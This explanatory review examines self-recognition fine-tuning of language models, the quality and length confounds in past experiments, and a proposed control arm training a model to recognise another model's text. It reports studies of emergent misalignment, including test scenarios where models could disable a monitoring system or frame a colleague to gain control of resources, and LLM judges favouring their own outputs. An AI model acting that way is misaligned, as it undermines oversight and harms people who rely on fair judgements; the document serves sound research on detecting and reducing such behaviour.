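# Training a model to recognise another model's text as a control for self-recognition fine-tuning

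## What is self-recognition fine-tuning, and why does it need a control?

Self-recognition fine-tuning is further training that teaches a language model, a program that generates text, to identify text it wrote itself. Self-recognition is the model's ability to tell its own output from text by other sources, usually other models or people. Many papers call it self-generated text recognition, or SGTR. Researchers are interested in this ability largely because language models are used to grade the output of language models, and a grader that recognises its own work may give it higher marks.

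After self-recognition fine-tuning, models have also changed in ways the training did not target. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models which became better at recognising their own summaries also came to prefer them more strongly. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, found that harmful fine-tuning did less damage when models had first been trained in self-recognition. They suggest that self-recognition training "fortifies something general about the model's aligned character".

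That reading depends heavily on the text being the model's own. But the training also teaches a model to compare two authors' styles, and it would do so just as well if the target were another model's text. The obvious control is therefore to train the same model in the same way to pick out a different model's text, and compare what changes. No published study appears to have run that control in full, though some have come close.

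### The task and the training

One training example consists of a message and a correct answer. The following made-up message has the layout that St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, used for most of their training:

> Here is a user's request and two responses to it.
>
> Request: "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?"
>
> Response 1: "Cold makes the starch in the crumb turn back into crystals more quickly. The crystals hold less water, so the bread feels dry and firm."
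>
> Response 2: "Great question! Bread hardens because its starch recrystallises, and this happens fastest just above freezing. A loaf keeps better on the counter or in the freezer."
>
> You wrote one of these responses in an earlier conversation, and a different language model wrote the other. Which did you write? Reply "1" or "2" and nothing else.

If the model under training wrote the second response, the correct answer is the single character "2". St. Amand and colleagues test every comparison twice, once with the responses in each order, so a model that always answers "1" scores exactly 50%.

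The model has no memory of the earlier conversation, because answering a user does not change its weights (the numbers that determine its output). *AwarenessBench* (2026) therefore describes self-recognition as "amnesic authorship attribution". The model can use only the patterns in the text and whatever its earlier training left in it about how it writes. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" in a similarly narrow sense, to mean that the same underlying model wrote the text and judges it. They do not claim that the model has any notion of itself.

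The example above is pairwise, because the model sees two texts and picks one. In the individual format, the model sees a single response, is told that it wrote half of the responses in the pool, and answers yes or no. This is harder because it has no second text for comparison. In this format, some models answer "yes" to nearly everything and others answer "no". St. Amand and colleagues correct for this by giving equal weight to accuracy on the model's own texts and accuracy on other models' texts, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

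The candidate text can also be placed in different parts of the conversation. Chat models receive input divided into turns, some marked as the user's and some as the assistant's. In the user-tag format, the whole example is one user message, as above. In the assistant-tag format, the candidate responses appear as the model's own previous turns, and the final question includes a note that another system may have replaced them.

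Supervised fine-tuning means further training on examples with known answers. The model reads the message and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. If *x* is the message and *y* the correct digit, each step lowers the loss −log *p*(*y* | *x*). The loss is about 0.69 when the model gives the two digits even odds, and it approaches zero as the model becomes certain of the correct one. The loss doesn't measure whether the model recognises authorship, so any change to the weights that makes the correct digit more probable will lower it.

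Most recent experiments carry out this training by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA uses *W* + *BA*, up to a scaling constant, where *B* has 4,096 rows and 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts only the roughly 262,000 numbers in *B* and *A*, compared with nearly 17 million in *W*. The correction in this example has rank 32, the value that both St. Amand and colleagues and Tagade and colleagues chose for the open models they trained. Although the correction is small, it acts on every input the model receives afterwards, including inputs unrelated to authorship.

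The datasets are small. Tagade and colleagues used 2,000 examples, each with a news article and two summaries of it, one by the model being trained and one by Anthropic's Claude. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) included the method as a baseline with 500 articles, and it underperformed, possibly because of the smaller dataset.

### How well models do without training

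Researchers disagreed for some time about whether models can do this task before any fine-tuning, and measurements by St. Amand and colleagues partly explain why. They tested 21 models from seven providers in the user-tag formats, and 13 of them in every format. The texts came from 250 prompts in four domains: summaries of how-to articles, open-ended chat, safety-sensitive questions and programming problems. Each model responded to every prompt and then tried to pick out its own responses.

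The results vary widely with format and domain. Pairwise comparison gave higher median accuracy and a wider spread than individual judgement, and the user-tag format gave higher accuracy than the assistant-tag format. In user-tag pairwise tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 reached about 80 percent or more in all four domains, and Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95 percent on the how-to summaries. Most models scored much closer to 50 percent when judging individual texts. The ranking of the models also varied between domains. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, did much worse on code when it wrote out its reasoning first.

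Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below 50 percent in several domains of the pairwise test, which guessing cannot explain. A model that regularly picks the wrong text can evidently tell the two texts apart, but must be choosing between them based on something other than authorship.

A likely candidate is quality. Arena is a public website where people vote between two anonymous responses, and its operators turn the votes into ratings on the Elo scale familiar from chess, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time. St. Amand and colleagues took the rating of the model making the judgement, subtracted the rating of the model that wrote the other text, and fitted a straight line:

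accuracy = intercept + slope × rating gap

The regression fits a separate intercept for each model in each domain and one shared slope. The rating gap explains 23 to 34 percent of the variance in accuracy within each model and domain, depending on the format. The average intercept is the expected accuracy when the two models have equal ratings.

| Format | Fitted accuracy at equal ratings | Change per 100 rating points | Configurations clearly above chance at equal ratings |
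|---|---|---|---|
| User-tag pairwise | 0.599 | 0.15 | 17 of 23 |
| User-tag individual | 0.540 | 0.06 | 19 of 23 |
| Assistant-tag pairwise | 0.598 | 0.09 | 9 of 12 |
| Assistant-tag individual | 0.516 | 0.05 | 8 of 12 |

A configuration here is a model run either with or without written reasoning, and "clearly above" means that the 95 percent interval is entirely above 0.5. The scoring correction for individual texts halves the slopes in those two rows, which is much of the reason they are flat.

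In the user-tag pairwise format, the average line gives about 75 percent accuracy against a model rated 100 points lower and about 45 percent against one rated 100 points higher. At equal ratings it gives 60 percent, which is still above chance, with individual models ranging from 44 percent (Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) to 78 percent (Qwen 3.0 80B). It is less certain how much of that excess is self-recognition, because Arena ratings average over all kinds of requests, and two models with equal ratings may still differ in how well they summarise or write code. St. Amand and colleagues also did not control for the length or correctness of the responses. They point out that their intervals are somewhat too narrow because all the models faced the same pool of opponents.

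### The quality heuristic

The tendency to claim authorship of whichever text looks better is called the "quality heuristic". The observation goes back to *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether models could identify themselves through something like a bank's security questions. Ten models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3, wrote questions whose answers were meant to reveal their author. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose. The researchers removed answers that named a model or a company, then showed each model a question with two, three or five answers, always including its own, and asked it to find its own.

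Some models scored well above chance and others well below it. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88 percent of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30 percent of the time. Models tended to choose the stronger model's answer, whether or not it was their own, in an order that resembled public leaderboards (GPT-4 was the exception). The pattern stayed much the same when Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred, without mentioning authorship. They concluded that the models were picking the "best" answer, regardless of which model wrote it.

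A model asked to pick its own text from a pair might simply choose the better one. If two models did this, judged quality identically and had no cue to their own authorship, they would always choose the same text. One would be right exactly when the other was wrong, so their success rates would add up to 1. For Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5, the rates add up to 1.18. The excess could come from self-recognition, but it could equally arise because GPT-3.5 is a less reliable judge of quality and misses the better answer more often than Claude 3 Opus does. The two rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, which illustrates how hard it is to infer self-recognition from a choice between two texts.

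Features other than quality also matter. Davidson and colleagues noticed that high accuracy often went with stock openings. Llama 3 70B often complimented the user or expressed excitement about the question, and Claude 3 Opus often began with a mild refusal and then answered anyway. With answers limited to 100 words, Claude 3 Opus identified its own 82 percent of the time when they had such a preamble and 62 percent when they had neither a preamble nor a refusal.

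Later work has confirmed that the heuristic is strong, but has not shown that it explains all of the models' choices. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found that ten newer models attributed almost all text to the GPT and Claude families, regardless of its source. St. Amand and colleagues showed models pairs of responses and used nearly identical prompts to ask either which response was their own or which was better. How often a model picked its own text under one question predicted how often it did so under the other, with an R² between 0.61 and 0.89 across the four domains. The relationship was weaker for individual texts, with an R² between 0.04 and 0.75.

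If a strong model is trained to tell its own responses from a weaker model's, picking the better response will usually give the right answer. Fine-tuning can then lower the loss simply by making the model apply that rule more consistently. This will raise both its measured self-recognition and its tendency to choose its own text when asked which response is better. Neither increase would require the model to have learned anything about itself.

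### Three outcomes

A shift after training can show up in several kinds of behaviour, and three of them matter most here.

Self-preference is a model's tendency, when judging quality, to favour its own text over text of equal quality by others. Equal quality is essential because a strong model that ranks its own work first may be right, but it is difficult to ensure in practice. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known self-preference experiments and traced an average of 89.6 percent of the measured effect to the evaluator's uncertainty. Judges make errors on hard questions, and these can look like favouritism. Some bias remained after the correction, and its cause is unsettled. One proposed cause, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews alongside self-recognition, is familiarity. Judges may favour text that they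 find easy to predict, and a model's own text tends to be easy for it to predict. Comparing a model's judgements of the same texts before and after training partly avoids the problem of matching quality, because the quality of the texts stays constant while the judge changes.

An identity answer is what a model says when someone asks who or what it is. These answers are useful because they can be checked. Tagade and colleagues asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times, counted how many answers contained the right name or developer, and grouped the answers by similarity to see how many different ones the model gave.

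A self-report is a model's statement about its own traits, values or likely behaviour. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), for example, fine-tuned models rated themselves on a scale from aligned to misaligned. An experimenter has to compare a self-report with the model's behaviour to find out whether it is true, because knowing the model's name or developer is not enough.

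These outcomes differ in how closely they resemble the training task. A pairwise test of self-preference has the same layout and the same two possible replies as a training example, and differs only in the question. Identity answers and self-reports usually involve no pair of texts, so a shift in them would be harder to attribute to a rule for choosing between two responses.

### Rival explanations of a shift

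After self-recognition fine-tuning, a model may rank its own text higher or describe itself differently. There are at least four possible explanations for such a change, and more than one may be true.

The training may have changed how the model represents itself. On this account, the model has an internal representation that links the "you" in a question to its name, character and writing style, and practice in answering "which did you write?" strengthens or changes those links. Behaviour that depends on the representation would then change too, even if it has little to do with the training task. Tagade and colleagues lean towards this kind of explanation, but add that the training's usefulness does not depend on whether pairwise self-recognition is genuine self-knowledge.

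The model may instead have acquired a general skill at telling authors apart. Text contains the cues for this, since classifiers can attribute a passage to its source model with high accuracy, according to earlier work that *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites. Such a skill could raise self-preference without any change in self-representation. If a model already slightly preferred features of its own style, getting better at detecting them would let it act on that preference more consistently. To test this possibility, St. Amand and colleagues trained two models to claim another model's text as their own and checked in which direction their preferences changed.

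A cruder possibility is that the model learns to choose text with certain features. In the example about bread, it could get the right digit by picking whichever response opens with "Great question!", or the longer one, or the one that reads better. A model that can tell authors apart can look for either author on request, but a model with this habit would make the same choice whatever the question. Because the replies are still "1" and "2", the habit would carry over easily from "which did you write?" to "which is better?".

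Finally, fine-tuning of any kind has side effects. Betley et al., in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Such broad harmful behaviour after training on narrow bad data is called emergent misalignment. Researchers at OpenAI report that small amounts of additional fine-tuning can reverse it, even with data unrelated to the original bad examples. Fine-tuning can also do more basic damage, as in some of Panickssery and colleagues' training runs, after which the models produced "summaries" that contained only the characters "1" and "2". A model in that state would also fail to give its name, but this would not show that it had lost its sense of who it was.

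Here, the learner is the model being trained, the target is the model whose text is the correct answer, and the opponent is the model whose text is the wrong answer. The control is a matched other-model arm, in which the same learner gets the same training but with another model as the named target and none of the learner's own text in the examples. If a later shift comes from a general skill at telling authors apart, it should appear in this arm too. A shift that appears only when the learner is its own target would suggest a change in how the model represents itself.

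## What did earlier control tasks rule out, and what did they leave open?

Earlier work on self-recognition training has used controls, but a matched arm trained to recognise another model's text would be new. Panickssery and colleagues included several controls in 2024, when they first linked self-recognition training to self-preference. They trained copies of the same models on other tasks in the same format and checked whether those copies' preferences also changed.

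### Training on length, vowels and readability

Panickssery and colleagues used 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each article had one summary by a person and one each by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models wrote one-sentence summaries for XSUM and three or four short highlights for CNN/DailyMail. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries, with one summary by the model being trained and the other by a person or one of the other two models. The largest training runs used 500 articles.

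The researchers tested each model on summary pairs from another 500 articles, asking in separate runs which summary it had written and which it preferred. The self-recognition score is the average probability the model gave its own summary on the authorship question, and the self-preference score is the same average on the preference question. After training on 500 XSUM articles, GPT-3.5 went from 0.54 to 0.90 in self-recognition and from 0.58 to 0.90 in self-preference. Much of the change carried over to CNN/DailyMail, where self-recognition rose from 0.48 to 0.74 and self-preference from 0.43 to 0.75. Across all the models, the relationship between the two scores was roughly linear.

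The controls asked about features that have nothing to do with authorship. One copy of each model learned to pick the longer summary, another the summary with more vowels, and another the more readable one according to the Flesch-Kincaid formula. Two further copies learned to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. These are the scores for GPT-3.5 when training and test used the same collection:

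| Training task | XSUM: self-recognition | XSUM: self-preference | CNN/DailyMail: self-recognition | CNN/DailyMail: self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Own summary (500 articles) | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Longer summary | 0.572 | 0.567 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| More vowels | 0.600 | 0.598 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| More readable summary | 0.405 | 0.399 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
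| Always "1" | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Random answers | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

The control models fell on the same line as the models with self-recognition training, and Panickssery and colleagues count this in favour of their hypothesis that self-recognition causes self-preference. If fine-tuning on pairs of summaries raised self-preference for some unrelated reason, the control models should have been above the line, with more self-preference than their self-recognition would predict. Training GPT-3.5 to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary even cut its self-preference from 0.43 to 0.19, so training in this format does not always make a model favour its own text.

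Two of the controls, though, would have given the same result whether or not self-recognition affects preference. These trained GPT-3.5 to answer "1" or to answer at random. The researchers tested every pair in both orders, so a model that ignores the texts averages 0.5 on both questions, however often it answers "1". After either kind of training, GPT-3.5 scored within 0.001 of that average.

The three feature tasks are more informative, but they also suggest another explanation for the line. Training may have taught GPT-3.5 a single way of choosing between summaries, which it then applied to both questions. A model like that would lie on the line without recognising any author. Before training, GPT-3.5's two scores differed by about 0.05 on each collection. After training on any of the three features, or on authorship, they differed by no more than 0.02 on the collection used for training,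 as one would expect if this explanation were right. The score of 0.17 after length training also fits. GPT-3.5's own highlights were presumably shorter than most of the alternatives, so a model that kept choosing the longer text would keep passing over its own, whichever question it was asked.

Although the length-trained GPT-3.5 averaged 0.57 on both the authorship and preference questions on XSUM, it can't have been treating them in exactly the same way. When the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, it reversed its answer about authorship in 60 percent of pairs and its preference in only 16 percent.

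Length may also have helped with the self-recognition task. If choosing the longer CNN/DailyMail summary gives a score of 0.17, choosing the shorter one would give about 0.83, not far below the 0.96 that GPT-3.5 reached after self-recognition training. On XSUM, none of the three features gives a score above about 0.60 in either direction, so GPT-3.5 must have learned to use something else to reach 0.90.

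Panickssery and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They point out that if a model recognises its text by its verbosity, then verbosity is how self-recognition works and not a rival explanation for it. This is a fair point, since a model can only recognise its text by some feature. But the length-trained model may have begun to attribute longer texts to itself and to prefer them for that reason, or it may simply have begun to choose longer texts, and both would produce the same scores. Panickssery and colleagues say their controls are evidence for the causal hypothesis but cannot fully validate it.

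The researchers also checked whether fine-tuning had made the models better writers, which would have justified a stronger preference for their own work. Excluding the runs that damaged the models' writing, evaluators' average preference for the fine-tuned models' summaries over the original models' was 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 that would indicate no preference.

The quality heuristic isn't a good explanation for GPT-3.5's scores either. Human annotators preferred its summaries to Llama 2's in 58 percent of comparisons, and GPT-4's to its own in 57 percent. GPT-3.5 was therefore trained against both a weaker and a stronger model, and choosing the summary that annotators preferred would have been right only about half the time. Later experiments with a single fixed comparison model lack this safeguard.

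Panickssery and colleagues also changed the apparent author without any training, by labelling each summary with the name of its source and then swapping the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46. The stated author can evidently sway a model's preference even when the text stays the same. The effect was much weaker on CNN/DailyMail, where GPT-4's preference fell from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's preference hardly changed on either dataset. Because the labels named the source, part of the effect could reflect what the models had learned about the reputations of GPT-4 and its competitors.

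Most of this evidence comes from GPT-3.5, because the results for Llama 2 are erratic. When trained to always answer "1" on CNN/DailyMail, Llama 2 should have scored 0.5 on that dataset. Instead it scored 0.95 for self-recognition and 0.93 for self-preference, compared with 0.59 and 0.50 after self-recognition training.

### Reversing emergent misalignment

Tests of self-preference closely resemble the training task. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured emergent misalignment, which is much further from that task. They presented the work in a forum post in March 2026 and a paper in June, both titled *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment*. They have since retitled the paper *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*.

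Emergent misalignment seems to depend on more than the content of the harmful examples, which makes it a natural place to look for effects on a model's character. Betley and colleagues found that insecure code no longer caused it when the training data gave a harmless reason for writing such code, such as a computer security class. Wang, la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, linked the misalignment to a pattern of internal activity associated with a toxic persona. Tagade and colleagues noticed that harmful fine-tuning also reduced self-recognition to near chance in all three models they studied, although the training data had nothing to do with recognising text, so they tried training self-recognition directly.

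Tagade and colleagues made GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B misaligned by training them on examples of unpopular aesthetic preferences, risky financial advice or bad medical advice. GPT-4.1 received only the aesthetic preferences, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the other two datasets as harmful. The 2,000 self-recognition examples used XSUM articles, with Claude 2.1 as the other model. The harmful training came before the self-recognition training in the reversal experiments and after it in the prevention experiments. The researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

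The researchers measured misalignment in four ways. The first is the share of questions a model gets wrong on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false answers. In the second, the model answers eight open-ended questions on a range of subjects, and GPT-4o judges whether each answer is both coherent and clearly misaligned. The other two are scenarios in which the model could disable a monitoring system or frame a human colleague to gain more control over company resources. The model has no tools for carrying out these actions, so the scenarios test its willingness. The researchers also report the unweighted average of the four scores.

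The earlier control tasks replaced self-recognition with the same amount of other harmless training: correct financial advice, correct medical advice, or general knowledge questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. After harmful training on aesthetic preferences, GPT-4.1 had an average misalignment of 0.49, compared with 0.03 for the original model. Self-recognition and the three controls all reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.08. On TruthfulQA, the error rate was higher after self-recognition (0.25) than after the controls (0.12 to 0.15).

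Self-recognition training can therefore reverse emergent misalignment, but so can training on correct medical advice. This agrees with earlier results from Wang and colleagues, who restored alignment with a few hundred harmless examples, and from Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), who realigned models by training them further in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. On Qwen, self-recognition was the weakest of the four methods, while correct advice returned misalignment to near its original level on all three harmful datasets. Correct advice was also the best method on Seed, where self-recognition did better than general knowledge.

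Tagade and colleagues used a word-counting task to find out why harmless training works. The learner saw a summary by GPT-4o and had to reply with its word count. They had already found that, of the three harmful datasets, aesthetic preferences substantially reduced Qwen's ability to count words, risky financial advice slightly reduced it, and bad medical advice improved it. Training on word counting then reversed some of the misalignment from the aesthetic preferences, much of that from the financial advice, and none of that from the medical advice.

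Tagade and colleagues propose that harmless training reverses emergent misalignment only when it restores an ability that the harmful training damaged. The medical result supports this, but the financial result fits less well, because the reversal was large even though the model had lost only a little counting ability. They suggest that the counting practice may have restored other abilities as well. Three datasets on one model are limited evidence, especially for the claim that restoration is necessary. If the explanation is right, it could also account for the self-recognition result without giving the self a special role. All three harmful datasets had damaged self-recognition, so practising it would restore a lost ability, just as practising word counting did. Harmful training might also damage a model's ability to recognise other authors, in which case practising that skill should help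 too.

### Preventing it

When the harmless training came first, the four tasks no longer had the same effect. All of them reduced GPT-4.1's average misalignment after the harmful training, but only self-recognition improved all four measures. Training on correct advice worsened the TruthfulQA score but made the model less willing to disrupt monitoring, and training on general knowledge did the opposite.

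Results on the open models were more mixed. On Qwen, self-recognition gave the lowest average misalignment for aesthetic preferences and risky financial advice, while both kinds of correct advice left the model more misaligned after the risky financial advice than no intervention did. On Seed, self-recognition protected best against aesthetic preferences and bad medical advice, but correct medical advice protected best against risky financial advice. No method was best in every case. The argument for self-recognition is that it was the only method that never made misalignment substantially worse.

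This is the best evidence so far that self-recognition training does something the alternatives don't. Tagade and colleagues attribute the difference to a stronger aligned character. However, the tasks differ in many ways besides whether they involve the model itself. The advice datasets train a model to write whole answers, and one of them covers the same subject as the harmful financial advice that follows. Self-recognition training asks for a single digit and barely changes how the model writes. It may have fewer side effects for that reason alone, in which case training to recognise Claude's text would also have fewer.

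Results in the forum post also complicate the explanation in terms of character. Self-recognition training there used a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that described the model as a news-article summariser, while the harmful training used a different prompt or none. When Tagade and colleagues used the same prompt arrangement in both stages, reversal improved but prevention weakened in GPT-4.1 and Qwen. If prevention worked by strengthening the model's normal identity, matching prompts should have helped, because self-recognition training would then have strengthened the same identity that the harmful training later acted on.

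The researchers proposed that the summariser prompt had instead created a decoy, so that the later harmful training mostly changes the summariser and leaves the normal assistant relatively untouched. This effect would still involve identity, but it wouldn't require the model to recognise its own text. Training the model to recognise another author's summaries under the same prompt might create the decoy just as well.

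A related experiment on Qwen has a similar gap. Qwen's software normally adds the prompt "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" and a line about being a helpful assistant. Removing this prompt during the harmful training reduced misalignment on all three datasets, and more than halved it for risky financial advice. One reader of the forum post pointed out that showing a link to Qwen's identity would require tests with other prompts, including some that gave the model a different name. Any text that appears in both training and testing might have the same effect. Tagade and colleagues replied that they had no such results. Another reader reported that Qwen2.5-32B still became misaligned after training with an empty system prompt.

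### Picking the longer summary

Correct advice, general knowledge and word counting all differ from self-recognition in format as well as content. The forum post included a much closer control. The learner again trained on 2,000 examples, each with an article and two summaries, and answered "1" or "2", but it had to pick the longer summary instead of its own. This training had a minimal effect on misalignment in Qwen and Seed, whether it came before or after the harmful training, so Tagade and colleagues concluded at the time that the "metacognitive" part of self-recognition training, in which the model has to judge its own output, was crucial.

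For Qwen and Seed, the result is good evidence that the pairwise format isn't enough, but weaker evidence for metacognition. Comparing lengths is a narrow task, and a model that already does it fairly well would start with a low loss, so training would change its weights very little. Telling two authors apart may require more of the model, even when it wrote neither text. The paper's later results also count against the general claim, since correct advice and general knowledge reversed misalignment without requiring the model to judge its own output. The forum post measured misalignment only with TruthfulQA, where scores depend on what a model knows as well as whether it tends to tell the truth, as commenters noted.

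The "which is longer?" control fails for GPT-4.1 because its summaries are consistently longer than Claude 2.1's. When GPT-4.1's summary comes second, "2" is the correct answer to both "which did you write?" and "which is longer?". The two datasets therefore contain the same pairs of texts with the same correct answers, and only the wording of the question differs. A model could learn either task by choosing the longer text.

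This problem affects the self-recognition training as well as its control. GPT-4.1 may have learned to recognise its own style, or just a rule about length that happened to select its own summaries. Tagade and colleagues trained on XSUM articles and tested on CNN/DailyMail articles, which shows whether self-recognition transfers to other articles, but a preference for longer text could transfer too. They call Claude 2.1 an arbitrary choice of opponent and count this as a strength because the training still worked. But for GPT-4.1, that choice made it impossible to separate authorship from length.

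### Random labels

One control uses the same messages as self-recognition training, including the question about authorship, but randomly assigns "1" or "2" as the correct answer. On new examples, the best a model can do is give the two digits equal probability. Tagade and colleagues call this identity confusion and use it to test whether a disrupted identity contributes to emergent misalignment or is only a by-product of it.

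Qwen and Seed became more misaligned after random-label and harmful training, in either order, than after harmful training alone. OpenAI's safety checks rejected every GPT-4.1 model that had gone through both kinds of training, so these models have no misalignment scores. Tagade and colleagues treat the rejections as qualitative evidence of severe misalignment. The rejections suggest a difference from self-recognition training, because GPT-4.1 models that combined that training with the same harmful data remained available for testing. But a rejection doesn't show how misaligned a model was or on which measures. In the comments on the forum post, the researchers mention early results in which random labels alone made GPT-4.1 slightly misaligned, though less so than harmful training did.

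The random labels may have done harm by confusing the model about its own identity, or simply by rewarding contradictory answers. Training on random labels for "which is longer?" or "which did Claude write?" would help to decide between these explanations. If either made misalignment worse by as much as the original random labels did, confusion about the model's own identity would be an unlikely cause. Panickssery and colleagues did train models to answer at random, but they measured self-preference, not misalignment.

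### What each control holds constant

The controls most similar to self-recognition training also use two summaries and a one-digit answer. Of these, only the random-label version includes the authorship question.

| Control | Outcome measured | Same as in self-recognition training | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer summary, more vowels, more readable (Panickssery and colleagues) | Self-preference | Two summaries of an article; answer "1" or "2" | The question concerns a feature of the text |
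| Always "1" or random answers (Panickssery and colleagues) | Self-preference | Answer "1" or "2" | The texts don't matter |
| Correct financial or medical advice (Tagade and colleagues) | Misalignment | Number of examples | The model gives advice and compares no texts |
| General knowledge (Tagade and colleagues) | Misalignment | Number of examples | The model answers exam questions |
| Word counting (Tagade and colleagues) | Misalignment | Number of examples; use of summaries | One summary; the answer is a word count |
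| Longer summary (Tagade and colleagues) | Misalignment | Number of examples; two summaries; answer "1" or "2" | The question concerns length |
| Random labels (Tagade and colleagues) | Misalignment | The entire message, including the authorship question | Chance determines the correct answer |

None of these controls trains a model to recognise another author. If self-recognition training changes a model more than length training does, the reason could be that the text is the model's own, or that learning to tell authors apart has effects that learning to compare lengths does not. A reader of the forum post asked Tagade and colleagues what they would expect from training a model to tell two unrelated models' text apart. They thought this might act like training on random labels or create another decoy identity, but they had not run the experiment.

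## How is a matched other-model arm built?

The reader who asked about two unrelated models had in mind an "Other" condition with "no self-referential signal at all". Tagade and colleagues replied that this would be hard to guarantee, because an outside model's text might resemble the learner's own if that model had played a part in the learner's training or if the two shared an ancestor. They would therefore want two models whose text the learner can tell from its own "extremely accurately" when shown texts in pairs.

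The worry is realistic because developers often train one model on another's output. Suppose Qwen had been trained partly on GPT-4's answers. Training Qwen to recognise GPT-4's text would then also teach it to recognise some of its own habits. The control would include a weaker form of the self-recognition training it is supposed to leave out, and any difference between the two arms would shrink.

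Another reader of the post proposed other-model training for a different purpose. Harmful fine-tuning had reduced GPT-4.1's self-recognition to about chance, even though the test used summaries that the model wrote after that training. The researchers thought these summaries looked much like the earlier ones. In an example they posted, about Daniel Radcliffe turning 18, GPT-4.1 wrote four short sentences both times, mostly on the same points. But they had not compared the summaries systematically. The harmful training could have changed how GPT-4.1 writes or damaged its ability to recognise its own writing.

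The reader suggested training model A to recognise model B's text, then showing A what B wrote after harmful training. If A still recognised the text as B's, B's style had survived, and B's failure to recognise its own text would suggest that its recognition was damaged. If A failed too, B's style had probably changed. The reader also suggested asking the original B whether it recognised the later text as its own. Neither test would show whether B had lost a general ability to tell authors apart or only the ability to recognise itself. To find that out, researchers would have to test B on pairs of texts from two other models, before and after the harmful training.

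### The possible arms

Anyone designing an authorship task has to decide whether the learner's own text appears, whether the question says "you" or names a model, and which text counts as correct. Suppose that the learner is Qwen, the outside models are Gemini and Claude, and all three summarise the same news article. These summaries are made up:

- Qwen's summary: "The council will close Mill Bridge for six weeks from 3 March while engineers replace its worn bearings."
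- Gemini's summary: "Mill Bridge shuts on 3 March. Expect a six-week detour while crews fit new bearings."
- Claude's summary: "Drivers will need another way across the river from 3 March, when Mill Bridge closes for six weeks of repairs."

Each row below is one training example built from them. Qwen sees the article, two summaries without their authors' names, and the question.

| Arm | Own text shown? | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Question | Correct reply |
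|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Yes | Qwen's | Claude's | Which summary did you write? | 1 |
| Named self | Yes | Qwen's | Claude's | Which summary did Qwen write? | 1 |
| Named opponent | Yes | Qwen's | Claude's | Which summary did Claude write? | 2 |
| Reversed-label | Yes | Qwen's | Claude's | Which summary did you write? | 2 |
| Random-label | Yes | Qwen's | Claude's | Which summary did you write? | 1 or 2, by coin toss |
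| Matched other-model | No | Gemini's | Claude's | Which summary did Gemini write? | 1 |
| Reversed-label, outside texts only | No | Gemini's | Claude's | Which summary did you write? | 1 |

In full, the example for the matched other-model arm would read:

> Here are a news article and two summaries of it.
>
> Article: (text of the article)
>
> Summary 1: "Mill Bridge shuts on 3 March. Expect a six-week detour while crews fit new bearings."
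>
> Summary 2: "Drivers will need another way across the river from 3 March, when Mill Bridge closes for six weeks of repairs."
>
> Gemini wrote one of these summaries, and a different language model wrote the other. Which summary did Gemini write? Reply "1" or "2" and nothing else.

The introductory wording matters as well as the question. The message Tagade and colleagues used begins by telling the model that it wrote some of the summaries, so if a researcher changed only the final question, every example in the control would still refer to the model as an author.

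Published experiments on self-recognition training appear to include only the self-recognition, random-label and reversed-label arms. The last row has a precedent in *Looking Inward* (2024), which studied whether models can predict their own behaviour. It trained a model to predict another model's behaviour, using prompts that addressed the model being trained as "you".

The self-recognition and matched other-model arms differ in both target and wording. The named-self arm helps separate the two effects. It uses the same texts and correct replies as self-recognition, so a difference between those two arms would have to come from the word "you". The named-self and matched other-model arms both use names, so a difference between them would suggest that the target matters. If Qwen shifted in the same way whenever it learned to claim a text as its own, even one Gemini wrote, the claim would matter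 more than the authorship.

Because of the bias towards GPT and Claude that Bai and colleagues found, a learner may bring strong expectations to any question that names either model. *AwarenessBench* avoids names in its self-recognition test. The model first sees two continuations of the same 128-character opening, one written by itself and one by a person, labelled Entity 1 and Entity 2. In one part of the test, it has to say which entity it is. In the other, it sees a new pair of texts and has to work out which entity wrote each one.

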